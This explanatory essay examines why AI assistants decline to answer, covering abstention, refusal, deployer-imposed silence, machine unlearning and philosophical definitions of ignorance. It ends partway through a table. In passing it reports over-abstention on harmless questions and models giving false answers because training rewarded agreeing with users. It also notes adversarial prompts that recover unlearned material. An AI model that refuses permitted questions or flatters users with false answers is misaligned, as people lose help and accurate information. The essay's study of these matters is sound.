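# Declining to answer and unresolved questions in AI systems

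## Four reasons an AI system may give no answer

A non-answer is any reply that does not give one of the possible answers to the question asked. AI assistants often give non-answers. An assistant may say that it does not know, decline because the information is dangerous, avoid a subject that a company has ruled out, or report that experts disagree. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Some non-answers result from how that program works, and others from how people train and deploy it.

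### How a reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. "I don't know" is produced in the same way as any other reply, so it does not prove that a gap in the model's knowledge caused it.

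At first a model only continues text. Its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company's models should behave, describes this step as fine-tuning on conversations in which the model plays a single participant. This later training largely determines which questions the model will answer. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), an essay on refusals as a form of governance, describes two common techniques. In the first, the model learns from prompts paired with ideal replies. In the second, reviewers rank alternative replies to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they prefer. If the examples and rankings favour declining a request for a poison recipe, the trained model will give a high probability to the opening words of a refusal when it receives a similar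 request. Developers can use related methods to teach a model to say "I don't know".

Training can fail to produce the intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new circumstances. Some non-answers are therefore accidental, as when a model refuses a harmless question because it closely resembles a dangerous one. Declining questions that the system could have answered correctly and safely is called over-abstention, and developers consider it a real drawback. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

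Another reason is that the model may have been instructed not to answer. The company behind a service is often a deployer, which builds a developer's model into a product and adds its own rules. (OpenAI calls deployers "developers" and Anthropic calls them "operators".) The deployer usually puts these rules in text placed before the user's question. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the deployer's, then the user's, so a shop's rule "do not discuss competitors' products" outranks a customer's question about one. OpenAI acknowledges that the customer may not know the rule exists. The rule may also come without an explanation, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a deployer's reasonable product decisions without requiring a justification.

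Some non-answers come from a filter rather than the model. Many services run this separate program to check questions before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user, and it can block either. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around its models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases, they received an error message that indicated a safety filter had stopped the request but gave no information about what the model could have said.

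### Confidence and calibration

A system needs to estimate which of its answers are unreliable before it can hold them back. Confidence is the probability that a system assigns, or is estimated to assign, to its answer being right. Engineers can compute it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or they can ask the model to state a number. Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the answers are right. This match is called calibration. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right.

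Suppose an assistant answers 100 quiz questions, 50 at 80% confidence and 50 at 60%. If it gets 40 of the first group and 30 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets only 30 of the first group right, it is overconfident on that group by 20 percentage points. Now suppose the well-calibrated assistant answers only when its confidence is at least 70%, so it answers the first 50 questions and declines the rest. It gets 80% of the questions it answers right, compared with 70% over the whole quiz, but it withholds 30 answers that would have been correct.

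A model's developer would want it to decline some questions, such as how to make a nerve agent, even if it were almost certain of the answer.

### Abstention as a single idea

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language models, is the most widely used account of the subject. It groups all these grounds for declining under the term "abstention", which it defines as "the refusal to answer a query" and traces to three sources.

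The first reason is the query, which may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what any human or model could know. The second is the model's knowledge. The system should abstain if it has too little confidence in its answer. The third is human values. The system should abstain if the question or the answer could compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or if someone asks for its personal opinions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about a book that does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock falls under human values.

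Wen and colleagues also state the idea formally. For a question x and a draft answer y, three functions each return a number between 0 and 1. The function a(x) measures how far the question can be answered, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in the draft, and h(x, y) measures how well the question and draft fit human values. A fourth function, r(x, y), determines how far the system abstains. If any of the three scores is 0, r equals 1 and the system abstains completely. If all three are 1, r equals 0 and the system gives the answer. In all other cases, the system's designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a threshold, and the result can be a partial abstention.

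Feeding every check into a single decision about whether to answer is sensible for an engineer. It serves the person who receives the reply less well, because r is a single number that doesn't show which score produced it.

### Four cases, one sentence

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain's website has an assistant built on a model that another company trained. Four customers each ask it a question and get the same reply: "I can't answer that."

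- **Case A.** The customer asks in what year the local branch opened. The year appears in nothing the model learned from and nothing it can look up. The assistant lacks the fact.
- **Case B.** The customer asks how to turn a cold remedy into an illegal stimulant. The model learned the chemistry from its training text, but its training also leads it to treat the answer as too dangerous to give.
- **Case C.** The customer asks whether a rival chain's cheaper ibuprofen has the same active ingredient as the branded tablets on the page. It does, and the model would say so, but the pharmacy has forbidden any talk of competitors' products.
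- **Case D.** The customer asks exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. Pharmacologists have proposed several mechanisms and have not settled the matter.

In cases B and C, the assistant "has the fact" only in the sense that it would give the right answer if the restriction were lifted. Whether that counts as knowing is a question for theories of ignorance.

Case A is an abstention, used here more narrowly than in the survey to mean a non-answer given because the system lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Case B is a refusal, given because answering is judged harmful, whether or not the system could answer. Case C is policy silence, where a developer or deployer has ruled out the topic even though an answer would be reliable and safe. Case D calls for an open answer, a reply stating that the question itself is unsettled, usually with the main positions. The assistant's four-word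 reply falls short of that because the assistant didn't mention that the question is open.

The survey's formula shows why one word is not enough to distinguish the four cases. The confidence score is near 0 in case A, the human-values score is 0 in case B, and the answerability score is low in case D. The system abstains in all three, and the abstention doesn't show which reason applied. In case C all three scores are high, so under the formula the assistant should answer. The formula accounts for the pharmacy's ban only if the designer writes the ban into the human-values function, and it is odd to call a retailer's wish not to discuss its rivals a human value.

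A common alternative divides non-answers into those where the system cannot answer and those where it should not. El Touny uses this division to condense a 16-category taxonomy that von Recum and colleagues published in 2024. "Cannot" covers obscure facts missing from the training data and questions to which nobody has the answer, while "should not" covers dangerous information and blocks that a developer has imposed. This separates A and D from B and C but does not distinguish the cases within each pair. Yet the customer in case A can ring the branch and find out, whereas no pharmacist in the country could give the customer in case D a settled answer. The customer in case C only needs to ask somebody else, but will lose money if they mistake C for D and conclude that nobody knows whether the two tablets are equivalent.

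### What the wording gives away

The word "can't" covers all four cases. It means inability in A and D, and prohibition in B and C. A fuller reply could make the difference clear, but assistants do not reliably give one. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests as prompts, which fall under case B, and the models replied with a refusal 77% of the time. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the provider's rules, 1% cited a lack of capability and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

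El Touny met the same problem as a user. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise two published pieces on the use of AI in the war in Gaza and cited "blocked content", with no explanation of who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied with the request, which makes case A unlikely. Beyond that, El Touny could only interpret the refusal, and read it as a developer's block (case C), a judgement about dangerous information (case B) and a filter on graphic material all at once.

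Systems can be designed to report why they gave no answer. *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of where models' knowledge ends, requires the model to label each reply as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal, and to give a confidence figure from 0 to 100. These labels still merge A with D and B with C, and they could be wrong because the model picks them itself. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a more dependable method for systems that answer from a fixed store of documents. Ordinary program code first works out why no answer is available, for instance because the topic is missing from the store, and the model then puts that reason into words. This works where the code can inspect the store, but nobody can inspect what a language model learned in training as directly.

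Evidence from inside the models gives some support for using a single word. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of closely matched questions. For example, one version might ask for the phone number of an invented person (case A) and another for that of a real private individual (case B). The models' internal activity shifted in much the same way for both kinds, with differences appearing mainly in the later stages of processing. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason. Itai and colleagues likewise found a component shared by all three of the survey's sources. However, in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found only a partial overlap and call the two behaviours "behaviorally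 similar but conceptually distinct". They also found that suppressing abstention made models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined.

If A and B share a mechanism, a developer who tries to stop a model from saying "I don't know" too often may accidentally weaken its refusals, which is a reason to measure the two separately. A shared mechanism does not mean that A and B have the same justification. These experiments used missing knowledge, faulty questions and harmful or sensitive requests. They did not test how a deployer's ban on a harmless topic, as in case C, shows up inside a model.

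### Replies that half answer

Many replies fall between an answer and a non-answer, and researchers classify them differently. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts "Most likely red" as an answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a broader definition of non-answers, which includes expressions of high uncertainty and remarks that the question is flawed. Wen and colleagues treat "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. The same model could therefore score quite differently on two tests without any change in its behaviour.

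Under the definition of a non-answer, any reply that gives one of the possible answers counts as an answer. "Most likely red" is therefore an answer with a hedge, and a guess that follows "I can't answer" is also an answer. Some studies track such mixtures. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which uses questions that an image cannot settle, gives every reply one main label and separately records whether it contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. A reply may also deal with one part of a request and decline the rest, as 4% of the replies in the study by Li and colleagues did, and then each part should be classified separately.

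A clarifying question ("Which *Casino Royale* do you mean?") is a temporary non-answer. It belongs with abstention because the system needs a detail that the user can supply. Correcting a false premise fits less well. If a customer asks which antibiotic cures the common cold, the right reply is that none does, because viruses cause colds. That reply is a non-answer by the rule because it names no antibiotic, and Lim and colleagues include false premises among the grounds for abstention. But the system doesn't lack knowledge here, and the customer learns more than they would from "I don't know". Silently swapping the question for an easier one is different, and Wen and colleagues class it as a failure to follow instructions.

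## Whether a system that withholds an answer is ignorant

The pharmacy's assistant replied "I can't answer that" both to the customer who asked what year the local branch opened and to the customer who asked about a rival's ibuprofen. It doesn't know the year but is withholding what it knows about the ibuprofen, so most people would call it ignorant only about the year. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of ignorance that can test this impression. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ignorance* (2017), philosophers who study knowledge largely neglected ignorance until around the turn of the century.

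### Three definitions

A person can be ignorant of a ball's colour, of how to solve an equation, or of a fact. Silva and Siscoe, in *Ignorance and Awareness*, deal only with facts. They put the competing definitions into a common form, in which S is the subject and p is any statement:

- On the Standard View, S is ignorant of the fact that p if and only if p is true and S does not know that p.
- On the New View, S is ignorant of the fact that p if and only if p is true and S does not believe that p.
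- On the Awareness View, which Silva and Siscoe defend, S is ignorant of the fact that p if and only if p is true and S is not aware that p.

The philosopher Pierre Le Morvan defends the Standard View, and Rik Peels defends the New View. The two views usually give the same result, because someone who doesn't believe something doesn't know it either. They differ when someone believes something true without knowing it. In *Ignorance is Lack of True Belief* (2011), Peels imagines walking into a living room and seeing that the clock reads 3 p.m. It is 3 p.m., but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours ago. His belief is reasonable but true only by luck, so most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. He is therefore ignorant of the time on the Standard View but not on the New View.

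An AI system can be lucky in the same way. Suppose the assistant in case A had learned from an article about a different branch in the same town, confused the two branches and answered "1998". If both branches opened in 1998, the answer is right by coincidence. The Standard View still counts the assistant as ignorant of the year, but the New View does not, provided that an assistant can have beliefs.

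Peels argues mainly from what people would ordinarily say. He thinks few would call the man with the stopped clock ignorant of the time. His more extreme example is a truck driver from Miami who believes against all the evidence that he will be the next president, and so believes that the next president lives in Miami. The next president turns out to be a congresswoman from Miami he has never heard of. Peels holds that the driver isn't ignorant of where the next president lives, though he is ignorant of many related facts. Many readers will resist this conclusion, and Peels concedes that if a defender of the Standard View still disagrees after reflection, the two sides have different intuitions.

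He therefore adds an argument about blame. Blameless ignorance normally excuses a person at least in part. A demolition contractor who had no idea that a barn was a historic monument has an excuse for knocking it down, but a contractor who correctly believed that it was one, on grounds too weak for knowledge, has none. The Standard View implies that the second contractor was also ignorant, so it wrongly predicts that he has an excuse. This argument is better than the one from ordinary speech, but it isn't decisive. A defender of the Standard View can reply that ignorance excuses only when the person lacks the belief. Le Morvan returned to the dispute in *Why the Standard View of Ignorance Prevails* (2013), and the dispute remains unresolved.

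A customer with a single question is served as well by a lucky right answer as by any other right answer. But the Standard View captures what matters to a company deciding whether to rely on the assistant for thousands of questions, because the assistant won't keep answering correctly by luck.

### Lacking a belief without being ignorant

In *What Ignorance Could Not Be*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020) argue that both older definitions give necessary but not sufficient conditions for ignorance. An ignorant person always lacks knowledge and true belief, but a person can lack both without being ignorant.

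Silva and Siscoe describe two people who seem to lack a true belief without being ignorant. One of them, Felice, is terrified of flying. She studies the accident records, finds strong evidence that her flight is safe, and concludes that she ought to believe it is, but her fear prevents her. She neither knows nor believes that the flight is safe, yet it would be strange to call her ignorant of the fact. Peels has acknowledged that such cases may force changes to the New View, though he considers them rare.

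Joyce's case is more ordinary. She reads the reported populations of Mexico and Myanmar and deduces that, if the reports are accurate, Mexico has more residents. Silva and Siscoe argue that a deduction causes a new belief and so must come before it. On their view, Joyce has briefly made the deduction without yet believing its conclusion, and she is not ignorant during that moment. Felice's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens in a fraction of a second.

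On this account, both women are aware of the fact. Silva and Siscoe link awareness to reasons by holding that someone who is ignorant of a fact cannot respond to it as a reason for doing or believing anything. Felice can board the plane because the flight is safe, even though she doesn't believe that it is. A practical test for an AI system is therefore whether a fact affects its other replies.

Duncan Pritchard and Anne Meylan hold that a person is ignorant only if lacking the fact also falls short of some standard that applies to that person. Silva and Siscoe take no side on this further condition. An assistant in a pharmacy arguably ought to have information about the maximum dose of paracetamol. It is much less clear that it ought to have the year in which a branch opened, so on Pritchard and Meylan's account case A might be a mere gap rather than ignorance.

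### Taking a fact out of a model

Cases A to D leave out a system that once had a fact and lost it. In 2014 Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain that obliged the search engine to remove links to outdated reports of his financial difficulties. Removing a link is fairly simple, but a language model has no single place where it stores such a report. Training spreads the effects of each document across the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers.

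**Case E** is the pharmacy equivalent. A customer asks whether the branch manager ever went bankrupt. The manager did, and the model learned it from an old newspaper report. The developer has since removed the fact at the manager's request, and the assistant now says "I can't answer that."

Engineers call this removal machine unlearning. They divide the training data into a forget set, here the newspaper report, and a retain set, everything else. They want a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set and performs as well as before on other subjects. They test whether performance has dropped on the forget set and held steady on the retain set. They also run attacks meant to detect whether a particular document was in the training data.

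Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, point out that engineers use "unlearning" for different results. In exact unlearning, the developer trains a new model from scratch on only the data to be kept. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing model's parameters to weaken the influence of the data to be forgotten. This takes much less computation, but traces may survive, and no standard test can prove they are gone. Some researchers also count suppression, in which a filter or an instruction blocks the output without changing the model. Aslam and colleagues deny that suppression is forgetting in any strict sense.

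Developers have used all of these methods. Before releasing version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data and trained the model from scratch, which amounts to exact unlearning. It did not remove the work of artists who had objected to having their styles copied. Aslam and colleagues take this as evidence that exact unlearning is possible when a company wants it enough, although most researchers consider it too expensive. Other researchers have tried to remove particular artists' styles by approximate methods, but one group found that adversarial prompts could still recover some of the removed material. GitHub used suppression for its coding assistant Copilot. After users found that Copilot could reproduce published code almost exactly, GitHub added a filter to block exact matches, but this did not change what the model had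 learned.

Whether the assistant in case E is ignorant depends on the method the developer used. After exact unlearning, it has no more information about the bankruptcy than a model that never saw the report. But exact unlearning removes only the document, so the new model may still learn about the bankruptcy if another article in the retain set mentions it. After approximate unlearning, the assistant may fail ordinary questions but still reveal the fact when someone tries harder to extract it. After suppression, it still has the fact, so it is in the same position as the assistant in case C.

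### A confident error

In **Case F**, the assistant gives a false answer rather than withholding one. A customer who avoids alcohol asks whether the pharmacy's own cough syrup contains any, and the assistant says firmly that it does not.

On Peels's account, the assistant is ignorant that the syrup contains alcohol. It can't be ignorant that the syrup is free of alcohol, because there is no such fact. The same reasoning applies to an example in Aslam and colleagues, in which a model has picked up false accusations of fraud against a man called Dorian from deleted forum posts and repeats them to anyone who asks about him. That model is already ignorant that Dorian committed no fraud. If unlearning succeeds, the model will no longer have a false view of the matter, though it may not have a true one either. It will still be ignorant, but it will no longer harm Dorian by repeating the accusations.

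Case F assumes that the assistant has no better information than the answer it gives. A model can also give a false answer while the right one is available to it, for example because training has rewarded agreeing with users. That would mislead the customer just as badly, but the model wouldn't be ignorant of the answer.

### The six cases compared

A comparison needs a working definition of knowledge for a model. Aslam and colleagues propose a minimal one, in which a system knows something if it has encoded it in a way that lets it reproduce it or act on it under suitable conditions. What the system knows must also be true. The table uses this definition and similarly undemanding ones for belief and awareness.

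| Case | What the assistant does | Standard View | New View | Awareness View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: year the branch opened | Withholds | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant |
| B: making an illegal stimulant | Withholds | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |
| C: ingredient of a rival's ibuprofen | Withholds | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |
| D: how paracetamol relieves pain | Withholds; should say the question is open | Ignorant, if there is a fact | Ignorant, if there is a fact and the system doesn't already believe it | Ignorant, if there is a fact |
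| E: bankruptcy, after exact unlearning | Withholds | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant |
| E: bankruptcy, after approximate unlearning | Withholds | Depends on what survives | Depends on what survives | Depends on what survives |
| F: alcohol in the cough syrup | Answers wrongly | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant |

The three definitions give nearly the same results here, so we can use them without settling the dispute between Peels and Le Morvan. Whether the assistant answers is a poor indicator of whether it is ignorant. It withholds an answer both in A, where it lacks the fact, and in C, where it has it, while in F it answers despite lacking the fact.

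A doctor who keeps a patient's diagnosis confidential still knows it, so a restriction on what people may say doesn't make them ignorant. The Awareness View's link to reasons gives a way to check whether the same is true of a machine. Suppose the customer in case C next asks whether it is safe to take the branded tablets and the rival's tablets together. If the pharmacy's rule makes an exception for safety warnings, the assistant will advise against it because the dose would double. That advice relies on the fact the assistant declined to state, which is that both contain ibuprofen.

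However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model contains the answer. A model may refuse the question about the stimulant because it detects the topic, even if its information about the chemistry is vague and mistaken. A customer could not tell from the reply whether the model was ignorant of the answer or only declining to give it.

Facts that a system has never stated are harder to classify. Peels observes that most adults believe that Barack Obama was not born five centuries ago, although hardly anyone has thought about it. On what he calls a dispositional account, a person already believes something if they are ready to believe it on considering it. On that account, a model would believe a vast number of things that nobody has asked it about. But Peels also describes a problem case for this account. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted a principle about sets that Bertrand Russell later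 refuted with a counterexample. Frege would surely have seen the force of the counterexample at once if it had occurred to him, yet he did not believe it beforehand. A model that gets a problem wrong when it answers immediately, but right when it first works through the steps, resembles Frege. It has all the information it needs, but it seems wrong to say that it had the answer before doing the work.

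In Case D, whether the assistant is ignorant depends on whether p is true. Paracetamol relieves pain, so there is almost certainly a fact about how it does so, and the assistant, like every pharmacologist, is ignorant of that fact. Other unsettled questions, such as which of two equally admired films is better, may have no correct answer, in which case there is nothing to be ignorant of. Kyle (2021), in *Truth and Ignorance*, shows why a definition of ignorance needs this truth condition. Some versions of the Standard View define ignorance simply as not knowing. Since nobody can know a falsehood, those versions absurdly imply that everyone is ignorant that Paris is the capital of Italy. Adding the truth condition removes the absurdity, but Kyle argues that the two main arguments for the original view don't support the amended one.

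The New View has its own difficulty with case D. On this view, a pharmacologist who accepts one of the proposed mechanisms on thin evidence and happens to be right is not ignorant of how paracetamol works, because the belief is true. The same would hold for a model that favoured the right mechanism only because its training text mentioned it most often. Peels can accept this, as he accepts the result about the truck driver, but it makes it too easy to avoid being ignorant about questions that nobody has the evidence to settle.

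Case F is the clearest example of ignorance in the table. In B and C, the assistant has the fact but withholds it. In A, it lacks the fact, but its reply is consistent with that. In F, it lacks the fact and gives no sign of this, so the customer has no reason to check the label.

### Whether a language model can be ignorant at all

A sceptic could reject the whole table by arguing that only something capable of knowing can be ignorant, and that language models cannot know anything. It would follow that no language model is ever ignorant, whatever it says or fails to say.

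The first premise has some appeal. A stone does not know what day it is, but nobody would call it ignorant, and a railway timetable with a missing page is incomplete rather than ignorant. The three definitions, as written, do not exclude the stone, so their defenders must be assuming that S is a thinker of some kind. The extra condition that Pritchard and Meylan propose would explain why the stone should be excluded, since no standard requires a stone to find anything out.

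Still, the premise is too strong. A creature that formed all its beliefs by wild guessing could never know anything, because a lucky guess is not knowledge, but some of its guesses would be true. On the New View, it would be ignorant only of the facts it had guessed wrongly or never guessed at. A supporter of the New View should therefore say only that what is ignorant must be capable of *belief*. The sceptic can adopt that wording, but must then show that language models cannot believe anything, not just that they cannot know anything.

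The second premise depends on what knowledge is. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five definitions from philosophy and works out what each would require of a language model. It also surveys about a hundred people, mainly philosophers and computer scientists, asking separately whether models know things now and whether they could in theory. The sceptic's argument requires that models could not know things even in theory, which is a much stronger claim than that the models of 2024 did not. A survey can't settle whether that claim is true, but specialists use "know" in several senses, so it is a mistake to present the premise as following from the word's meaning.

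Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, likewise separate the question of whether models have knowledge in the traditional sense of justified true belief from the question of whether, if they don't, they have some other kind. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a positive answer to the second question, arguing that models can acquire tacit knowledge, a notion taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a single internal state causes all the outputs that fit the rule, rather than a separate memorised response causing each one. A speaker can know a rule of grammar in this way without being able to state it. Tacit knowledge would refute the claim that models cannot know anything, but it would not show that they know particular facts, such as what a cough syrup contains, in the way a pharmacist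 does.

The sceptic's strongest argument concerns consciousness. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, avoid buying them, draw the obvious conclusions about people who wear them, and feel some revulsion at the sight of them. It doesn't matter what kind of brain or machinery produces the pattern, but feelings are part of it, so on Schwitzgebel's view something with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel reports a strong consensus that AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful way, and expects that consensus to break down without a new one replacing it.

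Schwitzgebel nonetheless thinks people will need a way to say what a robot or a model takes to be true. He proposes the term "belief*" for this, which doesn't imply that the system is conscious. A model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on that fact when it is relevant to other questions.

The proposal gives sensible results for the pharmacy once we allow for interference. The assistant in case C appears to fail the first condition, because it does not say that the two tablets share an ingredient when a customer asks directly. But Schwitzgebel holds that all such dispositions allow for interference. Someone who hates plaid dungarees may say nothing to a friend who has just bought a pair, and still believe that they are hideous. The pharmacy's ban interferes in the same way, and the assistant still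 acts on the belief* when it warns about the double dose.

The assistant in case F may have a false belief* if it denies that the syrup contains alcohol however the customer phrases the question. If its answer changes from one attempt to the next, it has no settled belief*. In either case, it lacks the true belief*.

The sceptic can reserve the words "know" and "ignorant" for conscious beings. The table would then need new labels, such as "ignorant*", but its contents would stay the same. Whether the system has the fact, lacks it or has the wrong one would still make the same difference to the person asking. The argument is therefore about whether a model has the relevant sort of mind, and it doesn't affect the differences between the six cases.

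### The claim that these systems are ignorant throughout

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of large projects, comes to the opposite conclusion from the sceptic. His *AI as artificial ignorance* (2025) reports some simple tests of AI systems and argues that they perform far worse than their publicity suggests. It explains the faults by comparing AI output with bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to conceal it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and aims only at an effect. According to Flyvbjerg, current AI likewise puts persuasion ahead of truth and has no concept of truth, so it produces "faulty and ignorant results".

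*The Polite Liar* (2025) collects several versions of this common comparison, including Sparrow and Flenady's description of AI text as speech indifferent to how things are. It also cites Munn, Magee and Arora, who trace the problem to training on human preferences, which can reward the appearance of truth over truth.

A speaker can be indifferent to the truth without being ignorant of it, though. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the facts but not base what he says on them. A salesman who praises every car in the showroom may still know which ones break down. If the comparison with bullshit is sound, a model's statements are poor evidence of what it has learned, but it doesn't follow that the model has learned nothing. The assistant that warns against taking two kinds of ibuprofen has plainly learned something.

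If having a belief required a concept of truth, which Flyvbjerg says models lack, then models would have no beliefs and would be ignorant of every fact on both the Standard View and the New View. But small children seem to know where their toys are before they have any concept of truth, so it is doubtful that belief requires one.

This version of Flyvbjerg's position and the sceptic's argument both assume that language models never know or believe anything. They differ only over whether something that can't know can still be ignorant. If it can, models are ignorant of everything; otherwise, they are ignorant of nothing. Neither conclusion distinguishes the assistant that lacks the year the branch opened from the one that has the ibuprofen answer but isn't allowed to give it. This is a good reason to look for an account in which a model can have some facts and lack others.

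### Choosing not to know

People sometimes prefer ignorance. Many of those at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline the test that would show whether they will develop it. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen so that the judges cannot see who is playing. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, in *Homo Ignorans* (2016), call this deliberate ignorance and define it as a conscious choice, by an individual or a group, not to seek or not to use information.

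Case E fits best, because somebody deliberately arranged for the assistant not to have the fact. In case A nobody chose for the assistant to lack the opening year, and in case F the error is an accident. But case E differs from Hertwig and Engel's standard examples, in which the same person makes the choice and goes without the information. Here the manager makes the request, the developer carries it out, the assistant loses the fact and the customer goes without it, while the developer's staff may still remember the bankruptcy.

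There can be good reasons for such a choice. Aslam and colleagues draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that forgetting can be a moral duty when remembering would unfairly fix a person's identity, as with a juvenile's criminal record. They add that machines change what people can reasonably demand. Nobody can require a friend to forget an embarrassing episode completely, because human memory doesn't work that way, but a developer can retrain a model without the document, at some expense, so the demand at least makes sense.

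Cases B and C qualify only under the part of the definition about not *using* information. Aslam and colleagues describe suppression as "knowing X but choosing not to act on it", but they say that machines may lack the kind of agency that makes people responsible for such choices. In case C the choice is clearly the pharmacy's. In case B the developer made the choice by training the model to refuse, even if the model now refuses requests no one at the company foresaw.

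In both cases, the customer is left without information and did not choose to be. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry uses the term agnotology for the study of one version of this, ignorance that governments or businesses deliberately produce or maintain in others, as tobacco companies did about the effects of smoking. A shop's silence about a competitor's tablets is far less serious, but it is closer to what the tobacco companies did than to declining a medical test. Case B is closer to another debate in the same entry, about whether whole societies should aim to remain ignorant of certain technologies, such as ways of making weapons of mass destruction, because knowing them could do harm.

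An assistant that can search the web comes closer to choosing ignorance for itself. It could look up the year the branch opened, but it may reply "I don't know" without searching. If the pharmacy has switched off searching to save money, the choice is the pharmacy's. If the model skips the search after weighing its cost against the value of the answer, its behaviour resembles a decision not to seek information. But Hertwig and Engel's definition requires a conscious choice, and nobody can yet establish whether a machine has made one.

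## When abstaining is better than answering

The pharmacy's assistant doesn't know what year the local branch opened, but it could guess. Whether it should guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule for pattern-recognition machines in papers published in 1957 and 1970, and researchers still start from it. The rule applies to abstentions like case A, but not to refusals like case B, where the harm would come from a correct answer.

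### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a correct answer has no penalty, and abstaining has a fixed penalty α. If the system's best answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. Abstaining is therefore better when α is less than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is less than 1 − α.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) is a philosophical study of systems that can decline to answer. In one example, abstaining has a loss of α = 0.2 and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, so the system should answer only if its best answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. At 90%, the expected loss from answering is 0.1, half the loss from abstaining. At 70%, it is 0.3, so abstaining is better.

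The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that the system should answer if p exceeds 1 minus this ratio. If an error costs a company €50 and passing the question to a pharmacist costs €10, the ratio is 0.2 and the threshold is again 80%.

The penalty for abstaining, α, has an upper limit beyond which the system would never abstain. If a question has m equally likely answers, a random guess is wrong with probability (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two answers and 3/4 for four. If α were higher than that, guessing would have a lower expected penalty than abstaining. The same limit follows from the threshold. The most likely of m answers always has a probability of at least 1/m, because the probabilities add up to 1. A threshold of 1 − α therefore has no effect unless it is above 1/m, which requires α to be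 below (m − 1)/m.

For questions with two possible answers, the threshold must therefore be above 50%. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a corresponding result for systems that have to learn the answers from error-free examples. The option to abstain brings no benefit at thresholds up to 50%. It can reduce the expected loss by at most half at a threshold of 75%, and to no less than a fifth at 90%. For some kinds of problem, the reduction is much smaller, however high the threshold.

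### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every error has counted equally. But when a program labels a tumour benign or malignant from measurements of its cell nuclei, missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for passing the case to a specialist.

Let q be the probability that the tumour is malignant. The label "benign" has an expected loss of 10q, and "malignant" has one of 1 − q. Of the three options, "benign" has the lowest expected loss when q is below 5%, and "malignant" has the lowest when q is above 50%. The program should abstain when q is between 5% and 50%.

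A single confidence threshold cannot produce this result. The program should abstain when q is 8%, even though its confidence that the tumour is benign is 92%, but should answer "malignant" when q is 60%, with only 60% confidence. Schuster adds that the penalty for abstaining could also be higher when the tumour is benign than when it is malignant. That makes sense if abstaining leads to further tests, which a patient with a benign tumour would not need.

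### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among those answers but also lowers coverage. Suppose a system's confidence on ten questions is 98, 96, 93, 91, 89, 87, 84, 82, 65 and 55%, and its answers to the seventh and tenth are wrong. The table compares three thresholds and gives the total penalty for two values of α.

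| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate | Cost if α = 0.2 | Cost if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
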